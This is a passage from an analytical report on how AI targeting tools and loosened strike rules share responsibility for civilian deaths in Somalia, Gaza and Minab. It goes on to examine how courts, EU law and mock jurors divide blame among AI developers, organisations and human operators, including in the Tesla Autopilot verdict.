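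The timing of the strikes gives some evidence of which change mattered more. The table combines yearly totals from The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) with Waldhauser's count of at least 34 strikes in the last nine months of 2017, which Amnesty International cites. It leaves out four strikes that AFRICOM lists for December 2017.

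| Period | Rules | Maven in Somalia | Strikes per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Strict | No | 1.2 |
| April to November 2017 | Loosened | No | 3.8 |
| 2018 | Loosened | Yes | 3.9 |
| 2019 | Loosened | Yes | 5.3 |

The monthly rate tripled after the rules changed but before Maven arrived, and it barely changed in Maven's first year. About three quarters of the rise from 2016 to the average for 2018 and 2019 came before Maven. The two-year comparison hides this because its "before" period combines about fifteen months of strict rules with about nine months of looser ones.

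The new rules may not have caused three quarters of the rise. Serle counted 29 strikes in 2017 up to mid-November, and ten of them came after 14 October, when an al-Shabaab truck bomb killed more than 350 people in Mogadishu. Somali officials linked the extra strikes to the bombing, though AFRICOM would not confirm this. If the surge would otherwise have faded, Maven may have helped to sustain it, and Maven's effect would then be larger than the timing suggests.

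Yemen also shows that loose rules do not determine the number of strikes. The Trump administration had declared parts of Yemen an area of active hostilities too, and in 2017 the US carried out more than four times as many strikes there as in Somalia. In 2018, it carried out more in Somalia than in Yemen and Libya combined, so strikes in Yemen must have fallen by more than half.

Nobody used Maven in Somalia under the old rules, so there is no data for one of the four combinations of rules and software that a Shapley calculation needs. The two changes probably also interacted, since finding possible targets faster makes more difference when a commander can approve them without asking Washington.

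### Which strikes used AI?

Examining individual strikes would be better than comparing periods, but the military doesn't disclose which strikes used AI, and in at least one case it says it doesn't know whether AI was used. In February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that month that machine learning had helped find them. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

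According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), when reporters asked whether AI had played a part, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Airwars has read hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and says they don't look into the technology used to select the target. So even an honest and thorough assessment could fail to establish whether AI played a part.

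The use of AI in a strike does not show that the AI made a mistake. In 2019, US forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men returning from work at an olive press and blew off the right arm of a third, named Barakat. If people would not have noticed the vehicle in time, the detection was a but-for cause of the deaths. But the detection was also correct, because there was a vehicle. If the men were civilians, as Barakat says, the error was judging them hostile, which better computer vision would not have corrected. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

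The reported accuracy of the early models is therefore less useful than it sounds. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* quotes detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain. The low figure could reflect misses or false positives, and only false positives directly create false targets. Somalia was also not new terrain, because developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there.

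Some mistakes looked much the same before and after Maven. On 12 November 2017, a US strike near Darusalaam killed three farmers who had been irrigating their land late into the night, which is common in the region. On 9 December 2018, another strike killed a farmer who was irrigating land near Baladul-Rahma. Amnesty International believes that US forces may have mistaken the farmers for fighters in both cases, although AFRICOM said civilian casualties did not appear likely. The first strike is good evidence that such mistakes did not depend on Maven, which may or may not have been involved in the second.

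A useful record of each strike would show whether the software or a person first noticed the target, what evidence made it seem hostile, which rule applied and who approved the strike. Researchers could then compare strikes with and without AI in the same months and under the same rules. The comparison would still be unfair if analysts used the software mainly in difficult cases.

The military could run a better test by giving analysts archived drone video, showing Maven's detections to a randomly chosen half of them, and asking each analyst to judge targets under both the old and the new standard of proof. This would cover all four combinations of software and standard, including the one that never happened in Somalia. The test would measure how the software and the rules affect who gets approved as a target, but not how many more potential targets the software adds. To measure that, the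 military would need to count the detections that led analysts to open a case.

### Who counts as a civilian, and whose strike was it?

Any such study also needs a reliable count of the dead. By early 2020, AFRICOM had acknowledged two civilian deaths in Somalia, while Airwars estimated between 71 and 139 since 2007. Airwars' new minimum for only two of those years is 79, which is higher than its old minimum for the whole period, so it must have since added incidents or included reports it previously considered too weak.

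Some of the people AFRICOM does not count as civilian deaths may have been civilians. After a strike on a vehicle on 2 August 2018, it announced that it had killed four terrorists. An internal document obtained by The Intercept recorded that only two of the four men appeared to be armed, and that "circumstantial factors" linked three of them to al-Shabaab. Amnesty International concluded that three of the dead were civilians, two of them well-diggers. A study that used AFRICOM's labels to test Maven would count this strike as a complete success.

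Airwars' figures for US strikes may also include Turkish ones. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* (2024) found that Airwars attributed some 2023 strikes to the US based only on Somali references to "international partners", who could have been Turkish. The problem may have been smaller in 2018 and 2019. If Airwars wrongly attributed the same proportion of strikes and deaths to the US in both periods, the ratios in the first table would not change. If the proportion grew, the resulting change in the ratios would look like an effect of Maven.

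Outsiders now have less official information to check strikes against, and there are about twice as many strikes as in 2018. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that in 2025 AFRICOM stopped releasing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments.

### Could Maven have saved lives?

Supporters of military AI expect it to reduce civilian deaths. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* argues that AI could make target vetting faster and more accurate. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a study by the US defence research organisation CNA, finds many points in an operation where AI could help protect civilians. Palantir, which took over from Google as Maven's main contractor, told reporters that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

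Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia. Reducing harm may not have been a priority. According to an Inside Story review of Manson's book, the people behind Maven mainly wanted to save soldiers' lives and don't seem to have paid much attention to civilian casualties.

But the published Somali figures are as consistent with Maven preventing deaths as with Maven adding to them. Looser rules would probably have made strikes deadlier by themselves. If the rules alone would have raised deaths per strike from 0.39 to 0.60, and Maven kept the figure at 0.52, it prevented about 12 deaths over 153 strikes. If the rules would have raised it only to 0.45, Maven added about 10.

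### Lavender and the deaths a perfect classifier would leave

Much of the reported harm in Gaza came from deaths that the rules allowed in advance. Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), published by the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described software that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At one stage it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army reportedly checked a few hundred of them, found that about 90% had been marked correctly, and approved the list for wide use.

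One officer said the human check took about 20 seconds per target. According to Abraham, it was mainly meant to confirm that the target was male. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in 206 hours, whereas ten minutes each would take more than 6,000. Airwars quotes the officer as saying, "I had zero added-value as a human". The army reportedly allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant and more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander.

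The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It also said that analysts assess every target individually and that it does not strike when it expects excessive harm to civilians. Abraham's sources are anonymous, but the accounts of six officers with direct experience are hard to dismiss. Records of how long analysts spent on each target would show which account is closer to the truth.

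The reported check covered people whom Lavender had already marked, so its 10% error rate implies that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked were not militants. If the army checked 300 names, the margin of error gives a range of about 2,400 to 5,000. The check did not measure how many militants the software missed. One officer told Abraham that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days with too few targets, so the true error rate may have been higher later on.

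To see how much of the harm came from misidentification, imagine 1,000 strikes on the homes of people the software had marked. Each strike kills the marked person and some bystanders, and 100 of the marked people are civilians. A perfect classifier would have prevented those 100 strikes.

| Bystanders killed per strike | All civilian deaths | Avoided by a perfect classifier | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
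| 0 | 100 | 100 (100%) | 0 |
| 1 | 1,100 | 200 (18%) | 900 |
| 5 | 5,100 | 600 (12%) | 4,500 |
| 15 | 15,100 | 1,600 (11%) | 13,500 |

The bystander numbers are invented, and 15 is the lower end of the reported limit, not an average. But unless strikes killed very few bystanders, most of the deaths would have happened even with a perfect classifier. If the army had used the spare bombs on 100 real militants in their homes, the perfect classifier would have avoided only the deaths of the 100 wrongly marked people, or 2% of the total at five bystanders per strike.

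Abraham also describes practices that did not involve the classifier and would have caused deaths even if every target had been correctly identified. The army reportedly preferred to attack men at home, often at night when their families were there, and used unguided bombs on junior militants to save more expensive bombs. Sometimes the strike came hours after a signal that the target had come home, and the bomb killed his family after he had left.

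The software could still be a cause of these deaths, because we can compare what happened with an army without Lavender as well as with a perfect classifier. Abraham reports that before the war, the army reserved such attacks on homes for senior figures, and that vetting each target took much longer. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* similarly describes machines that produce thousands of recommendations in a fraction of the time people would need. If analysts could not have found most of the 37,000 by hand, the software was a but-for cause even of deaths in strikes on people it had identified correctly. The decision to bomb junior militants at home was also a but-for cause, because without it a longer list would have led to fewer strikes on homes.

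In the example with five bystanders per strike, then, the software's errors account for perhaps an eighth of the deaths if we compare it with a perfect classifier, but the software could account for most of them if we compare it with having no software.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American forces struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Baker (2026), in *Kill Chain*, reports that the strike killed between 175 and 180 people, most of them girls aged seven to twelve. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that it killed about 120 children. The figures are compatible if Baker's includes adults, but the subtitle of *Kill Chain* refers to 175 children.

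According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. All three explanations may be true, but each needs different evidence.

| Reported cause | What an inquiry would need to find out |
|---|---|
| Outdated intelligence | Would the building still have been a target if someone had corrected the record? |
| Ignored warnings | Who received them, and could that person have removed the target? |
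| Too much reliance on AI | Did anyone look at recent images, and if not, was it because they trusted the system? |

Early coverage focused on whether Claude, Anthropic's language model, had picked the school. Baker considers that debate almost wholly detached from reality, because the targeting ran on Maven, which hardly anyone was discussing. According to Airwars, Maven's software was using Claude at the time. In *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), The Next Web reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

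The case for blaming humans rather than AI is that people failed to update a record and disregarded warnings, and a person approved the strike. If the record wrongly described the school as a military building, even perfect software would have produced the wrong target. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports Palantir as saying there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

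That defence covers only one way software can contribute to harm. An inquiry should also ask whether the display showed operators how old the record was, because hiding the age of the data can make a human error much harder to catch. It should ask, too, whether a warning entered in one system reached the people using another.

The main reply to the "humans, not AI" account is that Maven let the military attack so many targets so quickly that people could no longer check them properly. Newsweek reports that Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Airwars cites a US admiral's claim that a team of 20 using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-strong targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion. If 20 people each worked 12 hours to vet 1,000 targets, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time, compared with 24 hours if 2,000 people did the same. These staffing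 levels come from other operations, so the calculation only illustrates how higher productivity can reduce scrutiny.

This reply fits poorly with a strike on the first morning, because armed forces usually prepare the targets for a planned opening attack well in advance. If the school had been on a list for months, somebody had time to look at a recent image of it, however fast the bombs fell that day. The number of targets would then explain more than speed would, because perhaps nobody rechecks old entries on a list of thousands. Knowing when the school was added to the list would help decide between the two explanations.

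Newsweek says the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike. Until it does, the accounts of outdated data and ignored warnings depend on what officials have told journalists, and officials from different agencies may prefer different explanations. There isn't enough evidence to divide responsibility for Minab.

### Precautions and command responsibility

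Applying the law of war doesn't require dividing the deaths between the AI and the changed rules, because the legal test is whether the people who planned, approved and carried out an attack met their duties. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) states these duties most fully. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians and do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The US, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but lawyers widely regard its core rules as customary law that binds every state.

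These duties apply both to refusing AI and to relying on it. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) cites an argument that constant care includes using new technology, such as AI, to give planners better information. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul mistakenly killed ten civilians, and Marguiles notes that the Air Force's inspector general found that a lack of high-resolution video had played a role. A commander could be failing in the duty of care by refusing a tool that would prevent such mistakes, or by relying on a tool without finding out how current its data are. Marguiles also cites work on the duty of intelligence agencies to give planners sound and comprehensive information. That duty would matter at Minab if the people who approved the strike had no reason to doubt the record.

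Much depends on what "feasible" means. Soldiers under fire may have only 20 seconds to decide, but an analyst checking names in an office usually has longer unless someone has set a quota. An army that chooses to have each analyst process dozens of targets a day can't reasonably argue that there was no time for better checks. The same applies to the timing of an attack. On 16 October 2017, the first of two US strikes on a suspected al-Shabaab vehicle in Somalia missed and killed two civilians in a roadside settlement. Amnesty International argues that US forces could have attacked before the vehicle reached the houses. They had identified the vehicle as intended, so the possible breach lay in when and where they fired.

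A fixed allowance of 15 to 20 civilian deaths raises a separate legal problem. The law requires planners to compare the expected harm with the military advantage of each attack, and the advantage of killing a junior militant is usually small. A ceiling could be lawful as an additional limit, but not as a replacement for that comparison. The Israeli military says it makes the comparison every time, while Abraham's sources describe something closer to a standing permission.

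The doctrine of command responsibility makes military commanders criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish. It fits AI errors badly because software is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime. An officer who honestly mistakes a school for a barracks usually lacks the intent that a war crime requires, so there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. A state can be responsible for an unlawful strike even when no individual is guilty of a crime.

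Commanders are also legally responsible for their own orders, and charges based on those orders may address the policy choices more directly. If a commander approves a list knowing that one name in ten is wrong, and limits the check to 20 seconds, the resulting deaths are foreseeable even though nobody knows which names are wrong. Prosecutors would still have to show that the commander intended attacks on civilians or, in some courts, recklessly accepted them. At Minab, the corresponding evidence would be the warnings. If someone with the authority to remove the school from the list received them, that person's decision matters more to the legal case than which program produced the target.

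## Whom do courts, laws and the public hold responsible?

Command responsibility belongs to criminal law. People harmed through a civilian decision-support tool usually have to bring a civil claim for money, where the standard of proof is lower. They must normally prove causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. A claimant can recover in full at a probability of 51% but gets nothing at 49%.

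This rule treats the screening office's two kinds of error very differently. The looser threshold wrongly flagged 1,140 people, and the strict one would still have flagged 380 of them. If the office had lost its scores, each of the 1,140 could show a two-thirds probability that the strict threshold would have spared them, so even the 380 might win. But for a child who died after the strict threshold left a report unflagged, the probability that the looser one would have saved the child was only one quarter. The looser threshold would have prevented about 25 of 100 such deaths, but no family could prove that its child was among the 25. Some American states soften the rule in medical cases by compensating patients for a lost chance of survival. Courts are also wary of deciding a case on statistics alone.

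Causing harm isn't usually enough for liability. In a negligence claim, the defendant must also have taken too little care. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, relies on the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge. It classes the omission of a precaution as negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Reading all 1,540 flagged files for ten minutes each would take the office about 257 hours, or roughly $10,300 at $40 an hour. If careful reading reverses 570 false flags, the office pays $18 for each needless investigation it avoids. It would be hard to defend an office that refused its reviewer the time.

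Htin argues that B, the burden of taking precautions, is often undefined for AI because a doctor can't check a pattern that only the software can detect. That may be true of some scans, but it is much less true of policy choices, since the cost of testing a cut-off on local patients or allowing ten minutes per file is easy to estimate.

### Dividing the bill

Under comparative fault, a jury or judge gives each party a percentage of the fault, and the percentages add up to 100. Jurors set the percentages without a formula, by considering how careless each party was and how closely that carelessness was connected to the harm, so the figures mix causation with blame.

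Suppose a court awards a family $100,000 and assigns 30% of the fault to the developer, 60% to the office and 10% to the screener. The office, as the employer, would normally pay the screener's share too. If each party owes only its own share and the developer is bankrupt, the family receives $70,000. Under joint and several liability, the family can collect the whole $100,000 from the office, which can then try to recover $30,000 from the developer. This shifts the risk that the developer can't pay from the family to the office, without changing anyone's share of the fault.

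### A jury divides a crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while reaching for a dropped phone. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025)). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. The following split, in millions of dollars, is based on the damages reported by the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025).

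| | Benavides's parents | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | 59.0 | 70.0 | 129.0 |
| McGee's 67% | 39.5 | 46.9 | 86.4 |
| Tesla's 33% | 19.5 | 23.1 | 42.6 |

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing its total to about $243 million. Florida makes each party pay only its own share of compensatory damages. Under joint and several liability, Tesla might have owed most of the $129 million. If McGee had been injured and sued, the same percentages would have left him with nothing in most states, because those states bar claims by anyone who bears most of the fault.

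In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. That admission makes his distraction a but-for cause, though not necessarily the only one. The plaintiffs said Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, monitored drivers more closely and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. If any of these changes would have prevented the crash, the design was a but-for cause too.

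Tesla replied that no car on sale in 2019 had all these features or could have avoided the crash. This argument concerns the reference case, which Florida law partly settles by judging a design against the state of the art when the company made the product. But a feature can be feasible before any competitor sells it, and blocking a system on unsuitable roads doesn't require the car to detect a parked vehicle. The case against Tesla is weaker on whether McGee would have watched the road if Autopilot had been unavailable, which nobody can test.

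Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal (2026)). Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Tesla calculates that limit from its own share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million. If the limit were calculated from the full $129 million, it would be $387 million and the award would stand. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), last updated in July, lists the appeal as pending.

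One argument on appeal concerns the threshold for braking. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, points out that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane will also brake more often for hazards that aren't there, and another car may hit it from behind. The trade-off is real, but the brief's discussion of it gives no rates for missed hazards or false alarms. Without those rates, a court can't tell whether the extra braking would prevent more crashes than it would cause.

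The case is an imperfect guide to score-based tools. Autopilot acts until the driver intervenes, whereas a screening score has no effect until someone acts on it. Tesla also made the software and set its limits, with no hospital or agency choosing a cut-off and employing the operator. A jury in a sepsis case might have to divide fault among a developer, a hospital and a nurse. The hospital would usually pay the nurse's share, so the split between those two would matter more for the nurse's reputation than for how much anyone pays.

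### How mock jurors judge radiologists

Experiments, unlike real trials, can vary one fact at a time. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people judged two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest, and the patient later died. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, which gave different information about an AI tool. The brain case gave these results.

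| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and its false omission rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The false omission rate is the share of the AI's all-clear results that are wrong. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right, and that seeing the error rates corrects this assumption.

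Some of the extra blame when the AI found the bleed may be reasonable. The finding shows that the scan contained enough information to detect the bleed, and it gave the radiologist a reason to look again. The strength of that reason depends on the tool's precision, which jurors can't guess. If only one flag in 20 is right, dismissing a flag after a careful look is often good practice, even though some dismissals will miss a real bleed.

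Lawyers will also argue about which error rate to show. At the strict threshold, the screening office's tool has a false omission rate of about 2%, but it misses 40% of the people with the condition. A radiologist's lawyer who wanted to show that even good software misses cases would prefer the 40% figure. Jurors who heard only the 2% figure might conclude that the tool almost never fails.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a later study by the same researchers, tested with 282 participants whether it mattered how the radiologist worked. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, and 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. A second reading takes time, and the hospital usually decides how much time radiologists have, so jurors may blame a radiologist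 for management's policy choice.

Disagreeing with an AI does not always increase blame. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked a representative sample of 2,000 US adults about a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and harmed a patient. Accepting advice to give standard care protected the doctor, but rejecting advice to give nonstandard care gave no similar protection. Participants seem to have judged doctors by ordinary medical practice as well as by whether they followed the AI's advice.

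### Blame for the machine, its maker and its user

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) had participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a main driver and a backup driver shared control. Either driver could be a human or a machine. If only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. If both had, they blamed the machine less than they otherwise would. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix faulty systems. The Benavides jury also assigned the larger share of blame to the driver, McGee, but one verdict can't confirm a bias, and his conduct was unusually reckless. The jury also awarded punitive damages, which suggests it was willing to punish the manufacturer.

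Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three experiments with 1,153 people in total. The first described an AI that rejected a job applicant. In the second, a hospital's AI classified an emergency patient with signs of a heart attack as non-critical. After eight hours, the patient either saw a doctor and received medication or died without proper care. The AI gave either no reason for its decision, an ordinary medical reason, or an openly sexist one. The third experiment repeated this design with more kinds of patient and illness.

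In every scenario, participants heavily blamed both the developer and the organisation using the AI. A patient's death mainly increased blame for the hospital. In the second experiment, the death's effect size was 0.07 for the hospital and 0.02 for the developer, on a scale where 0.06 counts as medium. A discriminatory reason had the most effect on blame for the developer (0.06). This division makes some sense, because developers control how a system reaches its results and hospitals control where they use it. But the hospital had done the same thing whether or not the patient died, so participants learned nothing new about its conduct from the death.

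An ordinary explanation of the decision did not change how much participants blamed anyone. Participants who said the machine was at fault blamed its developer more, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Lima and colleagues suggest joint and several liability as a starting point for laws that match these attitudes. The attitudes support holding several parties responsible, but they don't show that any one of them should pay for all the harm.

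### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, despite having little control over it. Blaming the nearest human protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by taking the force of a crash. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) develops the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447, after which public accounts concentrated on operators' mistakes.

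Htin applies the idea to the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. US crash investigators found that Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres because it was worried about false alarms. The driver had no part in that policy choice but could still have watched the road, so the case is clearer evidence that blame was unevenly distributed than that the operator was innocent.

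The experiments support only part of Elish's account. Mock jurors punished radiologists for rejecting a correct AI finding, but a radiologist who made the same mistake as the AI fared about as well as one who had no AI. Neither radiologist lacked control. Awad's finding that machines get less blame when a human also errs fits Elish's account better. Lima and colleagues found strong blame for organisations, but their scenarios included no nurse or recruiter who could have been blamed instead. The three managers who blamed the cheese factory's operator in Douer and Meyer's work are a closer match, but they are a very small sample.

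None of these experiments varied who set the threshold or how long the operator had for each case, as a direct test would need to. In such a test, all participants could read about a nurse who dismissed a correct sepsis alert, and half could also learn that the hospital's threshold produced 24 false alerts for every true one. If that information shifted blame from the nurse to the hospital, the crumple zone would exist partly because jurors don't hear such information. If it didn't, better evidence at trial wouldn't be enough to protect operators.

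### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools that sort emergency patients and tools that help police assess a person's risk of becoming a crime victim. The Act does not cover purely military systems. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the EU agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most uses the Act lists, including these two, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices.

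Providers must manage foreseeable risks and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. They must design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias and override its output. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using most of the listed high-risk systems.

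Htin objects that laws like this one require a human overseer without ensuring that the human can oversee anything. The duty to give overseers authority and support partly answers this objection, but the Act sets no minimum time per case or acceptable ratio of false positives to misses. A provider can state a system's accuracy without giving its precision at the deployer's base rate.

Under the Act, responsibility for a threshold depends on how the organisation set it. A hospital that picks a cut-off from the range in the provider's instructions is probably still a deployer. If the hospital changes the system in a way the provider did not plan for, and the change affects compliance with the Act, the hospital can also take on the provider's duties.

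Victims can seek compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, since the AI Act does not itself provide it. Member states must apply the directive from 9 December 2026 to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. When an AI system is too complex for the victim to explain, courts must presume a causal link if the victim also shows that the defect or the causal link is likely, but the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. Htin's description of the directive leaves out the likelihood requirement and the manufacturer's right to rebut.

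Under the directive, unlike Florida's rule, a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink because a third party also contributed to the harm. If the same crash happened in the EU and a court found the car defective, the injured bystander could claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which could then make a claim against the driver. Likewise, a developer sued over a sepsis tool couldn't reduce the family's compensation by showing that a nurse was also careless. But it could argue that the tool worked properly and the hospital chose a bad cut-off, in which case the tool may not be defective.

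That argument leaves a gap for people harmed mainly by policy choices. A hospital that only uses a tool is not normally its manufacturer, so the family would have to sue it under national negligence law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made some of these claims easier by letting courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The product rules also cover only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury and damage to property or data. A family that suffered a needless investigation could claim only if it led to such damage, for example a medically recognised psychological injury.

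### Suing an American public agency

In the United States, people can sue a government only where the law lifts its immunity. The Federal Tort Claims Act does so for many negligent acts by federal employees, but it keeps immunity for "discretionary functions", which courts interpret as decisions involving policy judgement. Choosing how many false positives to accept in return for fewer misses will often qualify. That immunity does not cover an employee's breach of a fixed rule, such as a manual's instruction to read every file. A victim may therefore have a better claim over an operator's lapse than over the policy that made such lapses likely. State immunities vary.

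Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a city or county has to pay for a violation of constitutional rights only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. An individual officer's mistake is not enough. The officer can be sued separately, but has qualified immunity unless the conduct violated a clearly established right.

Misses seldom lead to a successful constitutional claim. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), a county left a young boy with his father despite repeated reports that the father was beating him, and the father caused the boy permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not generally require the state to protect people from private violence. Under that rule, a family whose child died after a low risk score would struggle to bring a constitutional claim, even if the threshold was indefensible. A wrongful arrest is different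 because the police restrict the person's freedom, which is why Robert Williams could sue Detroit.

Immunity can also affect who pays and how much the plaintiff recovers. In the earlier example, suppose neither the office nor the screener can be sued. If the developer owes only its 30%, the family receives $30,000 of the $100,000. Under joint and several liability, the developer may have to pay the full amount, including the 70% that the court assigned to the office and the screener. States differ on whether a court may assign fault to an immune party.

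### Green's case against human oversight

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that many of the laws intended to protect people from algorithms make matters worse. Green examined 41 documents: 23 passed or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents on criminal risk assessments or Allegheny County's screening tool. All call for a person to oversee the algorithm's individual decisions. Green says most research suggests that people can't do this reliably, so requiring oversight makes a faulty tool look acceptable and lets vendors and agencies blame front-line staff for its errors.

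Australia's aged care assessments, in which the delegates are powerless, are an extreme case of the problem, and the nH Predict lawsuit may be a milder one.

The best reply is that oversight sometimes works, and we know something about when it does. Allegheny County's screeners caught many scores that were too low, Colorado's social workers seem to have used the scores well without a default, and Dane County's judge set less needless bail than the tool recommended. They had information the tools lacked and real authority to disagree with the tools. Removing these operators because others have 20 seconds to decide and a quota to meet would have done harm.

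Organisations, not just operators, are sometimes held responsible. Participants in research by Lima and colleagues blamed organisations heavily, and employers usually pay for their employees' negligence. The Benavides jury made Tesla pay even though it held the driver mostly responsible.

Green does not want to leave decisions to algorithms alone, so much of this reply is compatible with Green's proposal. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the decision in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval. Gathering that evidence would have quickly exposed a 20-second check. Changes made after approval are harder to deal with. A process that approved a tool only once, and did not require approval for new thresholds, would have missed both changes to the British police's face-matching threshold.
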